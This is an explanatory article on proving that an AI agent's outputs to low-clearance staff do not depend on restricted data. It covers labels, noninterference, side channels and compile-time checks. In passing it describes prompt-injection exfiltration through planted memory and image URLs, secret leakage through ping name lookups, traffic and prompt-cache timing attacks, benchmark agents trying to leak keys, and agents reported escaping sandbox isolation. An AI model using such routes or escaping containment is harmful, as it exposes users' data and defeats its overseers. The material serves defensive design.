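# Verifying that an AI agent's outputs to low-clearance readers do not depend on restricted data

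## What it means for an output not to depend on restricted data

Information-flow security is the part of computer security that studies what happens to information after a program reads it. Its basic question is whether someone who sees a program's output can learn anything from it about data they are not allowed to see. The field dates from the 1970s, and most of its results concern ordinary programs, in which a programmer wrote every step. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry out the tool calls it outputs. For example, an office agent may open personnel files for one person in the morning and, in the afternoon, write to someone who is not allowed to see them.

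Suppose a company's assistant writes a weekly note to all staff that includes news of who has joined and who has moved. The assistant can open a staff directory, which every employee may read, and a list of projects that management intends to close, which only three directors may read. It uses the directory to write the note and the list to answer the directors' questions about closures. The closure list is restricted data, meaning data that a given reader has no clearance to see (the formal literature calls such data "high" and public data "low"). Employees other than the directors are low-clearance readers, meaning people who see some of the agent's outputs but have no clearance for the restricted data. The company wants to be able to show that the note would have read the same if the list had been different.

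### The parts of the agent

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give a simple model of such an agent, built around a loop. On each turn, the loop gives the language model a context, the text it works from: the company's instructions, the request, and whatever the tools have returned so far. The language model replies with a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening the staff directory. If it requests a tool call, the loop runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the language model again. The planner is the part of the agent that decides the next tool call. In the most basic design, it does whatever the language model requests, so anything in the context can influence the decision. The tools read from and write to a store outside the conversation, which also holds whatever the assistant keeps from one week to the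 next.

The model's response to a context depends on its weights, the numbers that training produced. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted and public, which implies that the weights contain nothing restricted. That assumption is reasonable if the company rents a general-purpose model, but not if someone has fine-tuned the model on last year's board papers. The closure list can therefore reach the note through the current context, through memory left over from an earlier run, or through the weights, and a claim that the note does not depend on the list has to cover all three routes.

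### Labels and the join

A label is a tag on a piece of data that specifies who may read it or anything derived from it. The smallest useful scheme has two labels, L for public and H for restricted. L is below H, and data may move from L to H but not from H to L. Two labels are too few for most offices, where the directors and the payroll department have secrets from each other. A finer scheme uses the set of people who may read the data as the label. One label is at least as strict as another if its set of readers is a subset of the other's.

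When a program combines data, the result needs a label of its own. The join supplies it: the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as the label of each part. With sets of readers, the join is the intersection of the sets. In the case that Costa and colleagues work through, A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another. Anyone who reads the two documents pasted together reads both, so D must not see the result (D may not read the first) and neither may A (who may not read the second). That leaves

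{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The label {B} would protect the documents equally well but would needlessly exclude C, so the definition requires the least restrictive label that suffices. The ordering is partial because neither original label is stricter than the other. If two documents have no reader in common, the join is the empty set and nobody may read the combination.

In the company, the directory is labelled "all staff" and the closure list is labelled "the three directors". Any text derived from both takes the intersection of the two labels, which is the three directors. If the assistant opens both files in one conversation and then writes the note, the note inherits that label, and posting it to all staff breaks the rule. But the label records only that the note *might* have drawn on the list, since the assistant may have just copied the names of new employees and ignored the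 list. Determining whether the note depends on the list requires a definition of dependence, which labels do not provide.

### Noninterference

Later work builds on the definition in Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). The paper models a system as a machine whose state changes as users issue commands, and which shows each user an output determined by the current state. A group of users G does not interfere with a second group G′ if, for every sequence of commands, removing those issued by G would not change the output that any user in G′ sees after the sequence. Under this definition, the military rule that secrets must not flow to people with lower clearance means that, for any two levels, users at or above the higher one must not interfere with users at or below the lower one. To show how strong the condition is, Goguen and Meseguer consider a file that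 does not exist at the start. If the commands that create, change and delete the file do not interfere with a certain user, the system will always show that user that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done with it.

For the assistant, this means that deleting every edit the directors made to the closure list would not change the note the staff receive. But this test removes only commands entered while the system was running. If the list was already in the store at the start, the assistant could print it in full every week and still pass, because the note would be the same with or without the directors' commands.

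Later formulations close the gap by varying the data themselves. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, takes two starting memories that agree on all public variables and may differ on the restricted ones, runs the program on each, and requires the public variables to agree at the end (provided that both runs finish, a proviso that makes this the "termination-insensitive" version). Write p for the public inputs, h and h′ for two possible contents of the restricted data, and F for everything the low-clearance reader observes. A deterministic agent then satisfies noninterference if

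F(p, h) = F(p, h′) for every p, h and h′.

An agent's outputs do not depend on restricted data if the low-clearance reader observes the same thing in any two runs with the same public inputs and different restricted data. Two such runs are called paired runs.

The property allows no exceptions, so a company that wants staff to know how many projects will close, but not which, has to state that release separately as a declassification. The property does not rule out inference from public data, a problem that Goguen and Meseguer expressly leave aside. Suppose a project called Heron is on the list, the directory shows that eleven of its fourteen people have moved elsewhere, and the assistant remarks in the note that Heron seems to be winding down. If the assistant would have written the same note with Heron off the list, the note does not depend on the list. If the directors object to the remark,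 the problem is how the directory is labeled. A bland note that never mentions closures can still violate the property if the assistant would have made it more or less bland given a different list.

### Outputs that vary by chance

A language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can give two different notes. The equation above would then fail even for an assistant that had never seen the list. Requiring only that the set of *possible* notes be the same whatever the list contains is too weak, as Smith shows with an example from McLean. Two threads run in an order decided by a coin toss. One sets a public variable to a secret number between 1 and 100, the other sets it to a random number in the same range, and whichever runs last determines the final value. Every value from 1 to 100 is possible whatever the secret is. But the secret is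 written last half the time, and in the other half the random number equals the secret once in a hundred. An observer who guesses that the final value is the secret is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/200 = 101/200, while each other value has probability 1/200.

For language models the weak version is close to empty, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives nearly every text some tiny probability. The version that matters is probabilistic noninterference. In the formulation of Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, every sequence of publicly visible events must have the same probability from any two starting states that look alike to the low-clearance reader. In the notation used above,

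P(o | p, h) = P(o | p, h′) for every possible observation o and every p, h and h′.

The deterministic definition is the special case in which one observation has probability 1.

A small calculation gives a sense of what a violation is worth to a reader. Suppose the closure list is one of two, and the lists differ only in whether Heron is on them. The sentence "Please archive old project files" appears in the note with probability 0.30 if Heron is not on the list and 0.45 if it is, and nothing else in the note varies with the list. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. Here there are two outcomes, sentence present and sentence absent:

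½ × (|0.45 − 0.30| + |0.55 − 0.70|) = 0.15.

Now take an employee who thinks the two lists equally likely. Her best rule is to guess that Heron is on the list when the sentence appears and that it is not when the sentence is missing. The rule is right with probability 0.45 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, so overall

½ × 0.45 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.575.

The reader guesses correctly 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In general, when the prior odds are even, the best guess is correct with probability one half plus half the distance, so the reader learns nothing from the output only if the distance is zero.

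The 7.5-point advantage grows with repetition, and the note comes out every week. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, warn that channels of this kind are dangerous when an attacker can run the computation repeatedly and watch its statistics. If the list stays the same for ten weeks and each week's draw is independent, the employee can count how often the sentence appeared and guess "on the list" if the count is four or more. That rule is right about 69% of the time. The sentence itself is harmless, and a filter that searches for project names would not have stopped any of the notes.

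### Why no single run can show the property

Suppose an auditor has the complete record of one week: the public inputs, the closure list, every tool call and the finished note. She still cannot tell whether the note depended on the closure list. She would need to know what the assistant would have written with a different list, and the record contains only one.

Clarkson and Schneider distinguish rules about individual runs of a system from requirements on the whole set of runs, which they call hyperproperties. A system complies with a rule of the first kind if each of its runs is acceptable on its own. Access control is such a rule, since an auditor can go through a log and check each operation against the requester's rights. So is "do not write to the network after reading from a file". Noninterference is a hyperproperty, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs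 the system has. For a deterministic agent, two runs with the same public inputs but different outputs show a violation. For an agent that samples, those outputs may differ by chance, so a verifier has to compare two output distributions.

A company cannot clear a new version of the assistant by showing that it writes only notes the approved version might also have written. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the weaker requirement on possible outputs. A second system that always outputs the secret bit produces only runs that were possible in the first, but it reveals the secret every time. This cannot happen with rules about single runs, because if all runs of the old version were acceptable, any selection from them is acceptable too.

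### Why access control does not settle the matter

The usual way to protect the closure list is to restrict who may open it. Sabelfeld and Myers observe that such checks limit the release of information but not its propagation. The assistant has permission to open the list, so the check succeeds, and the mechanism does not control what the assistant then does with the contents. Giving permission only to programs that will not pass the contents on would require identifying those programs, which access control cannot do. As Sabelfeld and Myers point out, they are exactly the programs that satisfy an information-flow policy.

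The Bell–LaPadula model, developed at the MITRE Corporation in the 1970s for the US Department of Defense, controls writing as well as reading. A process may not read data above its own level or write to anything below it. Under the second rule, an assistant with clearance for the closure list could not post a note to all staff, even one that listed only birthdays. To allow such cases, the model exempts "trusted" subjects from the second rule. If the company declares the assistant trusted, the assistant can post the note, but the model offers no further assurance about its contents. Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to give components that much freedom. They preferred to state precisely how such a component may affect the rest of the system and then verify that it complies.

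The two approaches also define a leak differently. Bell–LaPadula covers reading and writing labelled objects. A cleared process can fill a shared disk without writing to a public file, but employees still learn something about its activity when their own files no longer save. Noninterference rules this out, provided that failed saves are included in what the low-clearance reader can observe.

### Explicit and implicit flows

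In ordinary code, restricted data can reach an output in two ways. In an explicit flow the program copies or computes the data into the output:

```
note = "Closing soon: " + closures[0]
```

In an implicit flow the data determine which action the program takes, and the action gives them away:

```
if "Heron" in closures: note = "No project news this week."
```

The second line puts no part of the list into the note, but an employee who knows how the assistant works will learn from the message that Heron is due to close. If there is no message, she learns that Heron is not on the list. Sabelfeld and Myers use a case of this kind to show why such leaks are difficult to catch with checks made while a program runs. When the condition is false, the program makes no assignment for the check to examine, but the reader still gets the information.

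When a language model writes the note, the corresponding line is `note = model(context)`. In the agent's code, this is an explicit flow from the entire context into the note. Inside the model, an analyst has no assignment or `if` to point to, and the shift from 0.30 to 0.45 in the example above could happen without any identifiable step that "used" the list. The model's choice of tool calls is an implicit flow. If Heron is on the list, the assistant might look up its manager in the directory or leave the project out of a meeting invitation.

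Costa and colleagues guarantee only the absence of explicit flows, a property called explicit secrecy, and they acknowledge that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may still infer a limited amount from it. They consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents, because enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding any tool call with public effects after any call that may have read restricted data. That seems right for an agent that keeps everything in one context and relies on labels to decide what may leave it. The definition itself is less restrictive, since it allows the assistant to open the closure list on Monday and post the note on Friday, as long as every possible wording of the note was as likely as it would have been with any other list.

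## Listing what the low-clearance reader can observe

In the definition of noninterference, F stands for everything the low-clearance reader observes, and the company has to list these observations before anyone can check the claim. An employee sees the text of the weekly note, when it arrives, whom the assistant invites to meetings, and how long it takes to answer her questions. If the company leaves one of these out of F, a proof that F does not depend on the closure list does not cover the omitted observation.

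The claim also has to cover the joint distribution of everything in the view, including whatever people with the same clearance could work out by comparing what each of them saw. Suppose the note opens with "Hello all" half the time and "Good morning" the other half. If Heron is on the closure list, "Hello all" notes go out in the afternoon and "Good morning" notes in the morning; if Heron is not on the list, the times are swapped. Taken alone, neither the greeting nor the time depends on the list, since every value has probability 1/2 in both cases, but an employee who sees both knows whether Heron is on the list.

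### Sources and sinks

A source is any point where data enters the agent, and a sink is any point where data leaves it towards a reader. For the company's assistant, a first inventory might look like this:

| Side | Point | What passes through it | Label of the data, or readers at the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Standing instructions | Text written by the IT department | All staff, unless the text mentions closures |
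| Source | Requests | A director's question about Heron | The three directors |
| Source | Retrieved documents | The staff directory | All staff |
| Source | Retrieved documents | The closure list | The three directors |
| Source | Tool results | Calendar entries, such as a meeting called "Heron: last steps" | The people invited |
| Source | Saved memory | What the assistant stored after Monday's session with a director | The join of everything in that session's context |
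| Source | Weights | Anything restricted in the text used for training | The people who may read all of that text |
| Sink | Weekly note | Wording, length, links, time of posting | All staff |
| Sink | Messages and invitations | Text, recipients, and whether one arrives at all | The recipients |
| Sink | Files | Contents, name, size, date of last change | Everyone with access to the folder |
| Sink | Web requests | Search terms, addresses, images loaded from outside | Website operators and network administrators |
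| Sink | Logs | Tool calls and their arguments | The IT department |
| Sink | Error messages | "Cannot open closures.xlsx" | Whoever made the request |
| Sink | Network traffic | Size and timing of encrypted packets | Anyone on the network path |
| Sink | Speed of reply | Seconds until the first word | Anyone who can query the assistant |

Some of these rows are easy to miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses eleven real attacks on agents, two of which used sinks that few people would have listed. In the first, a web page planted instructions in the saved memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app then kept loading an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's conversation in the image's address. In the second, the coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many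 commands that can contact outside machines, but not for `ping`, which tests whether a machine is reachable. Before `ping` contacts a machine, the computer looks up the machine's name on the network, and that lookup carried secrets out.

Both cases involved an attacker, but an assistant can also leak data through the same sinks by accident. If it searches the web for "redundancy rules Heron project", the search company receives the project's name. *Information-flow control*, Microsoft's description of its agent prototypes, suggests modelling links to any host outside an approved list as public channels.

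A list drawn up from the tools' documentation would have missed the name lookup. A safer method is to list every exit permitted by the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the underlying principle complete mediation, which means that every request crossing the boundary has to pass a checkpoint. If the assistant can reach the outside only through one gateway, the gateway's rules are the list of content sinks. This method works only if the agent cannot escape the sandbox. The same paper mentions a case in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

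Logs belong on the list because the people who run a system often lack clearance for its contents. The IT department is not allowed to read the closure list, but a full record of tool calls and arguments would reveal it. According to Microsoft's compliance guidance for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, the audit log records search activity but not the text of prompts and responses, which administrators have to retrieve with a separate tool. Leaving out the text helps, but the log entry still shows that a search took place.

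### How data gets its labels

Few sources come with a set of readers, so someone has to derive one. In Microsoft's prototypes, an email's readers are its sender and recipients. Files from a public code repository are labelled "public" and files from a private one "private". For a tool that supplies no labels, Microsoft proposes assuming that everything in the call may flow into the result, and labelling the results of any tool that requires a login as private. Sinks need a set of readers too. The example policy for posting to a channel in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, fetches the channel's current members before each message, because an older list would miss anyone who had joined since.

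A missing label changes what noninterference guarantees, because noninterference lets the public inputs p influence the output in any way and restricts only the influence of h. If the closure list loses its label and the system treats unlabelled data as public, the list moves from h to p. The assistant could then print the whole list in the note, and a checker would correctly find that the note depends only on data treated as public. Treating unlabelled data as restricted avoids this but blocks a good deal of harmless text.

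Labels go missing in ordinary products, and Microsoft lists several such gaps in Copilot. A label on a Teams team or a SharePoint site (a shared space for documents) does not pass to the messages and pages inside it. Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect meeting chats. A label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date, time or recipients, so a question such as "What meetings do I have on Monday?" returns unlabelled data. In the company, a meeting called at a day's notice between the three directors and Heron's manager would be informative even without its agenda.

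A label that is too coarse can also let data through. If "private" is a single label for all private repositories, a check based on it cannot stop the assistant from copying text from one repository into another with different readers. Microsoft's office products have a related problem when they combine sources. Microsoft states in its guidance for Copilot Cowork that new content takes the highest-priority label among its sources, and that a user can override the result. Priority ranks all labels in a single order, whereas the join allows for two labels when neither is stricter than the other. If the two documents from the earlier example have the labels {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, the combined document gets one of those labels, so either A or D can read text from a document they were not allowed to read.

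Labels also go stale, as when a director leaves or the company announces a closure but the list keeps its old label. Even a quick correction is not immediate. Companies can set a data-loss-prevention policy that keeps Copilot from processing items with certain labels, but Microsoft warns that changes to the policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The policy covers emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 but not calendar invitations, and it does not scan files that users upload into a prompt. It originally covered stored files only in SharePoint and OneDrive. According to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), it will extend to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all locations, with a rollout planned from mid-April 2026.

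Even accurate labels do not protect a document if the system checks only the permissions of the person asking and other people can read the answer. Copilot runs each prompt with the permissions of the user who submitted it, which is sufficient when that user is the only reader. But Channel Agent, an assistant in Microsoft Teams, answers inside a channel, where every member can read the reply. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent checks the asker's permissions but not those of the other members, so it may summarise a document that some of them cannot open. The person asking gets a warning, and administrators can switch the agent off. If a director asked such an agent about Heron in a channel open to all staff, the access check would succeed and all staff could read the answer.

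### When Copilot read labelled email

In early 2026 the exclusion rule for Copilot failed in production. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued service advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. In the advisory, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not seem to be affected. Alerts seen by The Stack, a technology news site, show that Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but it was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February.

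Microsoft confirmed the fault in a press statement, which ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* also carried. It said Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that the user had written, and that this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". If that is right, no low-clearance reader received restricted content directly from Copilot. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed trust boundaries within organisations, but it did not answer.

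Even on Microsoft's account, the failure matters for a claim of noninterference. Suppose the argument that the weekly note could not depend on the closure list had rested on a rule that kept labelled items out of the model's context. If a director had emailed the list to a colleague, leaving a copy in Sent Items, and then had Copilot draft the note, the argument would have failed, even though every label was correct and she was allowed to read the list. The inventory therefore has to list each folder and copy as a separate source, and someone has to test the rule on each of them. Tony Redmond, who runs Office365ITPros, pointed out that checking Sent Items seems an easy test.

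Redmond also tested the rule after the fix had reached his account. He sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and searched for the project with Copilot Chat. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft also documents that excluded items can still appear among an answer's citations. The rule therefore hides a document's contents but reveals that the document exists, which can itself be secret. Copilot limits the harm by showing items only to users with permission to open them, but an agent that answers on behalf of a better-cleared user has no such limit.

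### Message size and timing

A side channel is something observable other than the content of an output, such as its timing or length. A designer can close a side channel by making the observation the same whatever the restricted data is. If the assistant posts the note as soon as it finishes, the posting time may depend on how many closures it worked through. A scheduler that holds every note until nine o'clock on Friday removes this dependence, provided that the run always finishes by then.

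Padding is a weaker measure that reduces the number of values the observation can take. If a note can go out only at one of eight fixed times, its posting time reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but ten weekly notes could still reveal up to 30 bits. If neither measure is practical, the company can declare the channel out of scope, which removes it from F and narrows the claim.

Live conversations with the assistant are harder to protect than the note. A language model produces its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most services stream them to the user as they appear. Encryption hides the text of each message but preserves its size up to a constant:

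size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C.

An employee on the office network who cannot decrypt a director's conversation can still record the packet sizes and the time between packets. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths alone to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic of a question sent to a language model. They had a language model generate 100 variants of a question about the legality of money laundering, then sent each variant 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They inserted extra spaces at random so that cached prompts would not distort the timing. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and tested them on variants held back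 from training. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. The best result for each model ranged from 71.2% to 100%. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral's large model, the best classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone.

The researchers also projected results for a setting where only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, an observer could pick out at least a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. They extrapolated this figure from a much smaller test set and advise reading it conservatively.

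The experiments tested three partial remedies: adding random-length text to each message, sending tokens in groups, and injecting dummy packets. On GPT-4o mini, where they worked poorly, each lowered the score only from about 98% to between 93% and 95%. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk on most of the other models tested. Dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while other providers had declined or not replied. All the measurements predate those fixes. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding is probably enough to make the attack impractical with current techniques. But noninterference requires the traffic to have the same distribution whatever the restricted data is, and a score of 93% shows that the distribution still varies with that data.

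Agents add more to observe, because each tool call and each further model call produces its own traffic. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of 276,417 network flows recorded while agents worked, shows bursts of traffic near the start of each step. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to with a mean accuracy of 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing among six equally common categories. They also recorded 2,838 multi-agent runs and identified which of ten kinds of task the agents were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. The task remained detectable when the observer saw only one agent's traffic.

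Pouryousef and colleagues worked under laboratory conditions. They ran open models on their own server, and the observer knew the possible categories in advance and had labelled examples of each. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the commercial providers' fixes work, but they show that someone who never receives an output can see the choice of tool calls, which is an implicit flow. For example, if the assistant looks up Heron's manager only when Heron is on the list, the extra lookup changes the traffic.

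The company can close this channel by sending messages of one size at fixed intervals, with dummy messages whenever the assistant has nothing to send. This uses more bandwidth and slows replies. For the weekly note, it may be enough to route all the assistant's traffic inside a protected network that employees cannot watch. If the company instead declares the channel out of scope, the claim covers people who read the assistant's outputs but not a network administrator, an internet provider or a colleague on the same Wi-Fi who can watch the traffic.

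### Shared prompt caches

When a model processes a prompt, the server can keep the intermediate results in a cache. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the server reuses those results and the first token arrives sooner. The delay can therefore reveal something about what other people have recently sent. If a director has just sent the assistant a long document, an employee whose prompt begins with the same text may get a faster reply.

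Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this effect in September and October 2024. One user sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. The researchers compared the second prompt's time to first token with that of fresh random prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind. Their null hypothesis, that both sets of times came from the same distribution, is probabilistic noninterference where the reader observes only the delay. They rejected it only at a significance level of 10⁻⁸, which makes false alarms very unlikely.

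The audit detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them users in different organisations shared a cache. After Gu and colleagues disclosed the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

That change does little for the company, because its directors and employees belong to the same organisation. In the audit, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared a cache between users within an organisation but not across organisations. Gu and colleagues consider this a slight risk, give the example of a chief executive with sensitive business data, and note that the organisation controls who its members are. But the company's members have different clearances, which is why the weekly note exists. Even if the provider assures the company that customers cannot observe one another, employees may still be able to observe the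 directors.

The most direct way to close the channel is to give each clearance its own cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes a system that mixes a secret value tied to the logged-in user into each cache entry's key, so that one user's prompt cannot match another's entry. In the paper's tests, this component alone was necessary and sufficient to stop the attack. It works only if the server knows who the user is. If the assistant sends every request through one company account, directors and employees look like the same user and still share entries. The assistant would need to use separate accounts or pass on the clearance of each request. Instructions that are the same in every prompt can stay in a common cache, because a match on them reveals nothing about the directors.

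*Mirage* (2026) instead slows down fast replies until they look like ordinary slow ones. Delaying only the first token is not enough, because the model goes on producing others, which can then arrive bunched together and reveal the delay. *Mirage* pads to the 97th percentile of the delays without a cache match, because methods with less overhead that aimed to imitate the usual spread left detectable differences among the slowest replies. To limit overhead, it applies these measures only to requests that look like probing, so the speed of an ordinary employee's replies would still depend on what the directors had sent. That may be a sensible defence against attackers, but it does not support a noninterference claim, which covers every low-clearance reader, including those who do nothing suspicious.

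Leaving the cache out of scope is reasonable for people who only receive the weekly note at a fixed time. For employees who can question the assistant themselves, the exclusion is a serious limitation, because the claim would not cover what they can learn from the assistant's response times.

### Other requests in the same batch

Servers process requests in batches to make full use of the hardware. The grouping can change the words of a reply, even when the model is set to choose the most probable token every time, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The size of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers inside the model. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply follows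 from that choice. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, drew attention to this effect in 2025 in its work on nondeterministic inference.

In the company's case, the directors' work can affect the note through batch size. Suppose the directors send the assistant many more questions in weeks when the closure list is long. If those questions share a server with the run that writes the note, the list affects the size of the batches, which can change the note's wording even if the assistant never opens the list. An employee would find it hard to learn anything this way, since all the server's other traffic can also change the wording. But the equation for a deterministic agent requires identical outputs, so a single changed word violates it. Batching also complicates any later comparison of paired runs, because two notes may differ for reasons unrelated to the list.

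The company can close the channel by writing the note on a server that handles no restricted requests, or by using software that adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The separate server leaves hardware idle, and the fixed-order software can slow the model down. In principle, the server could also fill every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests. If the company rents the model, it may control none of this. It could then claim only that, given the same grouping of requests on the server, the note would have been the same with a different closure list. That claim rules out the list as an input to the note, but it leaves open whether the directors' use of the assistant affected the wording.

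## Checking the agent's code before it runs

If programmers had written every step of the assistant, the company could check its code for leaks. A static checker analyzes a program before it runs and draws conclusions that hold for every possible closure list, as noninterference requires. Such checkers build on the work of Denning (1976), who arranged labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, and used it to design mechanisms that certify programs automatically.

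*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) gave the first satisfactory proof that programs passing Denning's analysis were secure. The paper turned the analysis into a type system. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, already uses types to reject errors such as dividing a number by a word. In a security type system, each variable's type includes a label, and the compiler also rejects code that would move data to a variable whose label is too low for that data.

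### The label of the current branch

For each line, the checker works out two labels. The label of an expression is the join of the labels of all the variables in it, and a constant counts as public. The branch label is the join of the labels of all the conditions that decide whether the line runs. It is L outside any `if` or loop, and it rises to H inside an `if` that tests restricted data. An assignment `x = e` passes if

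label(e) ⊔ branch label ⊑ label(x),

where ⊔ is the join and ⊑ means "may flow to". The first term catches explicit flows and the second catches implicit ones.

Here is a short program for the weekly note. The programmer has declared `directory`, `joiners` and `note` as L, and `closures`, `closing` and `briefing` as H. Posting counts as an assignment to something all staff can read.

```
1  joiners = new_names(directory)
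2  closing = read(closures)
3  note = "Welcome to " + joiners
4  if "Heron" in closing:
5      briefing = "Heron closes this month."
6  post(note)
```

| Line | Label of the expression | Branch label | Label of the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | `joiners`: L | Passes |
| 2 | H | L | `closing`: H | Passes |
| 3 | L | L | `note`: L | Passes |
| 4 | H | L | None | Sets the branch label of line 5 to H |
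| 5 | L | H | `briefing`: H | Passes |
| 6 | L | L | All staff: L | Passes |

The checker accepts this program. Now suppose the programmer replaces line 5 with

```
5      note = note + " Please archive old project files."
```

The new expression contains only a public variable and a constant, so its label is L. The branch label is H, so the join of the two labels is H, which may not flow to `note`. The checker therefore rejects the program, even though the line copies nothing from the list. It does so without running either branch, so the check also covers weeks when Heron is not on the list and line 5 never executes.

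Smith gives an example of a program that leaks a secret number through a position in an array. The program writes a 1 into an array of zeros at the index given by the secret, then searches for the 1 and publishes its index. Every value in the array is a constant, so a rule that checks only the values' labels would miss the leak. To catch it, the rule for arrays has to include the index's label in the join.

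The rule compares labels rather than what the code does, so it also rejects some harmless programs. For example, if the code added the same sentence to the note whether or not Heron was on the list, the note would not depend on the list, but the checker would still reject the program. A rejection is therefore only weak evidence of a leak, although any program the checker accepts is proven not to leak restricted data.

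### What the soundness theorem promises

Volpano and colleagues proved that every program the type system accepts satisfies noninterference. The proof uses two lemmas that resemble the Bell–LaPadula rules on reading and writing. An expression with label L reads only L variables, and code that passes under branch label H assigns only to H variables. In lines 1 to 3 of the accepted program, paired runs execute the same code, and each assignment to an L variable computes the same value from the same public data. At line 4 the runs may take different branches, but the code in either branch changes only H variables, so both runs reach line 6 with the same note.

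The theorem covers programs in a simple language and compares only the final values of variables. It still requires both runs to finish. If line 5 were an endless loop that changed no public variable, the program would pass the check, but the note would never arrive if Heron was on the list.

The checker treats a model call as a function it does not look inside, and gives the result the label of the argument. In `note = model(joiners)`, the argument is labeled L, so the result is also L and the company can post the note. In `note = model(joiners + closing)`, the result is H, so the checker rejects the line. The theorem then applies as long as the model's reply depends on no restricted data except what the program passed to it, so the weights must not contain restricted data either.

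This works when a person wrote the assistant's program. Many agents now write their own programs, because one short program can combine several tool calls with loops and calculations. Each program can be checked only after the model has written it, so the check has to run again for every program.

### TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which the agent acts by submitting short programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language. The Scala compiler checks each program, and the program runs only if it passes. If it fails, the agent receives the error message and tries again.

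A program can write a file or contact a server only if it has a capability, which is a value that grants access to that one resource. The compiler records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. The type `String ->{f} Unit` describes a function that takes text, returns no useful value and may use the file `f`. The type `String -> Unit`, without the braces, describes a pure function, which has no capabilities and so cannot write, send, print or change anything outside itself.

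When a program reads a file in a folder that the company has marked as classified, it receives the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code cannot take them out. It can only hand a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions. For the closure list, an agent might submit these lines:

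```
1  val closures = readClassified("secret/closures.txt")
2  val hasHeron = closures.map(text => text.contains("Heron"))
3  closures.map(text => noteFile.write(text))
4  closures.map(text => if text.contains("Heron") then noteFile.write("No news"))
```

The compiler accepts line 2, which produces a wrapped true or false. Line 3 is an explicit flow and line 4 an implicit one, and the compiler rejects both because the function uses the capability `noteFile`. In the benchmark runs, one agent tried to print a GitHub access key from inside `map`, and another tried to write classified security recommendations to a file. The compiler stopped both attempts before execution.

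TACIT works without a branch label because a program can test a wrapper's contents only inside a function passed to `map`, and no such function can affect anything outside. An ordinary `if hasHeron` fails to compile because `hasHeron` is a wrapped value and `if` requires a plain one.

TACIT treats the code-writing model, which runs on someone else's servers, as a low-clearance reader. Whatever a program prints goes into the model's context, where a wrapped value appears only as `Classified(****)`. A second channel shows the real contents on the user's terminal. Values stay wrapped in later turns, but a capability expires at the end of the block of code that requested it. As long as nothing restricted enters the model's context, the model can write the weekly note and its wording can't reflect the list through that route.

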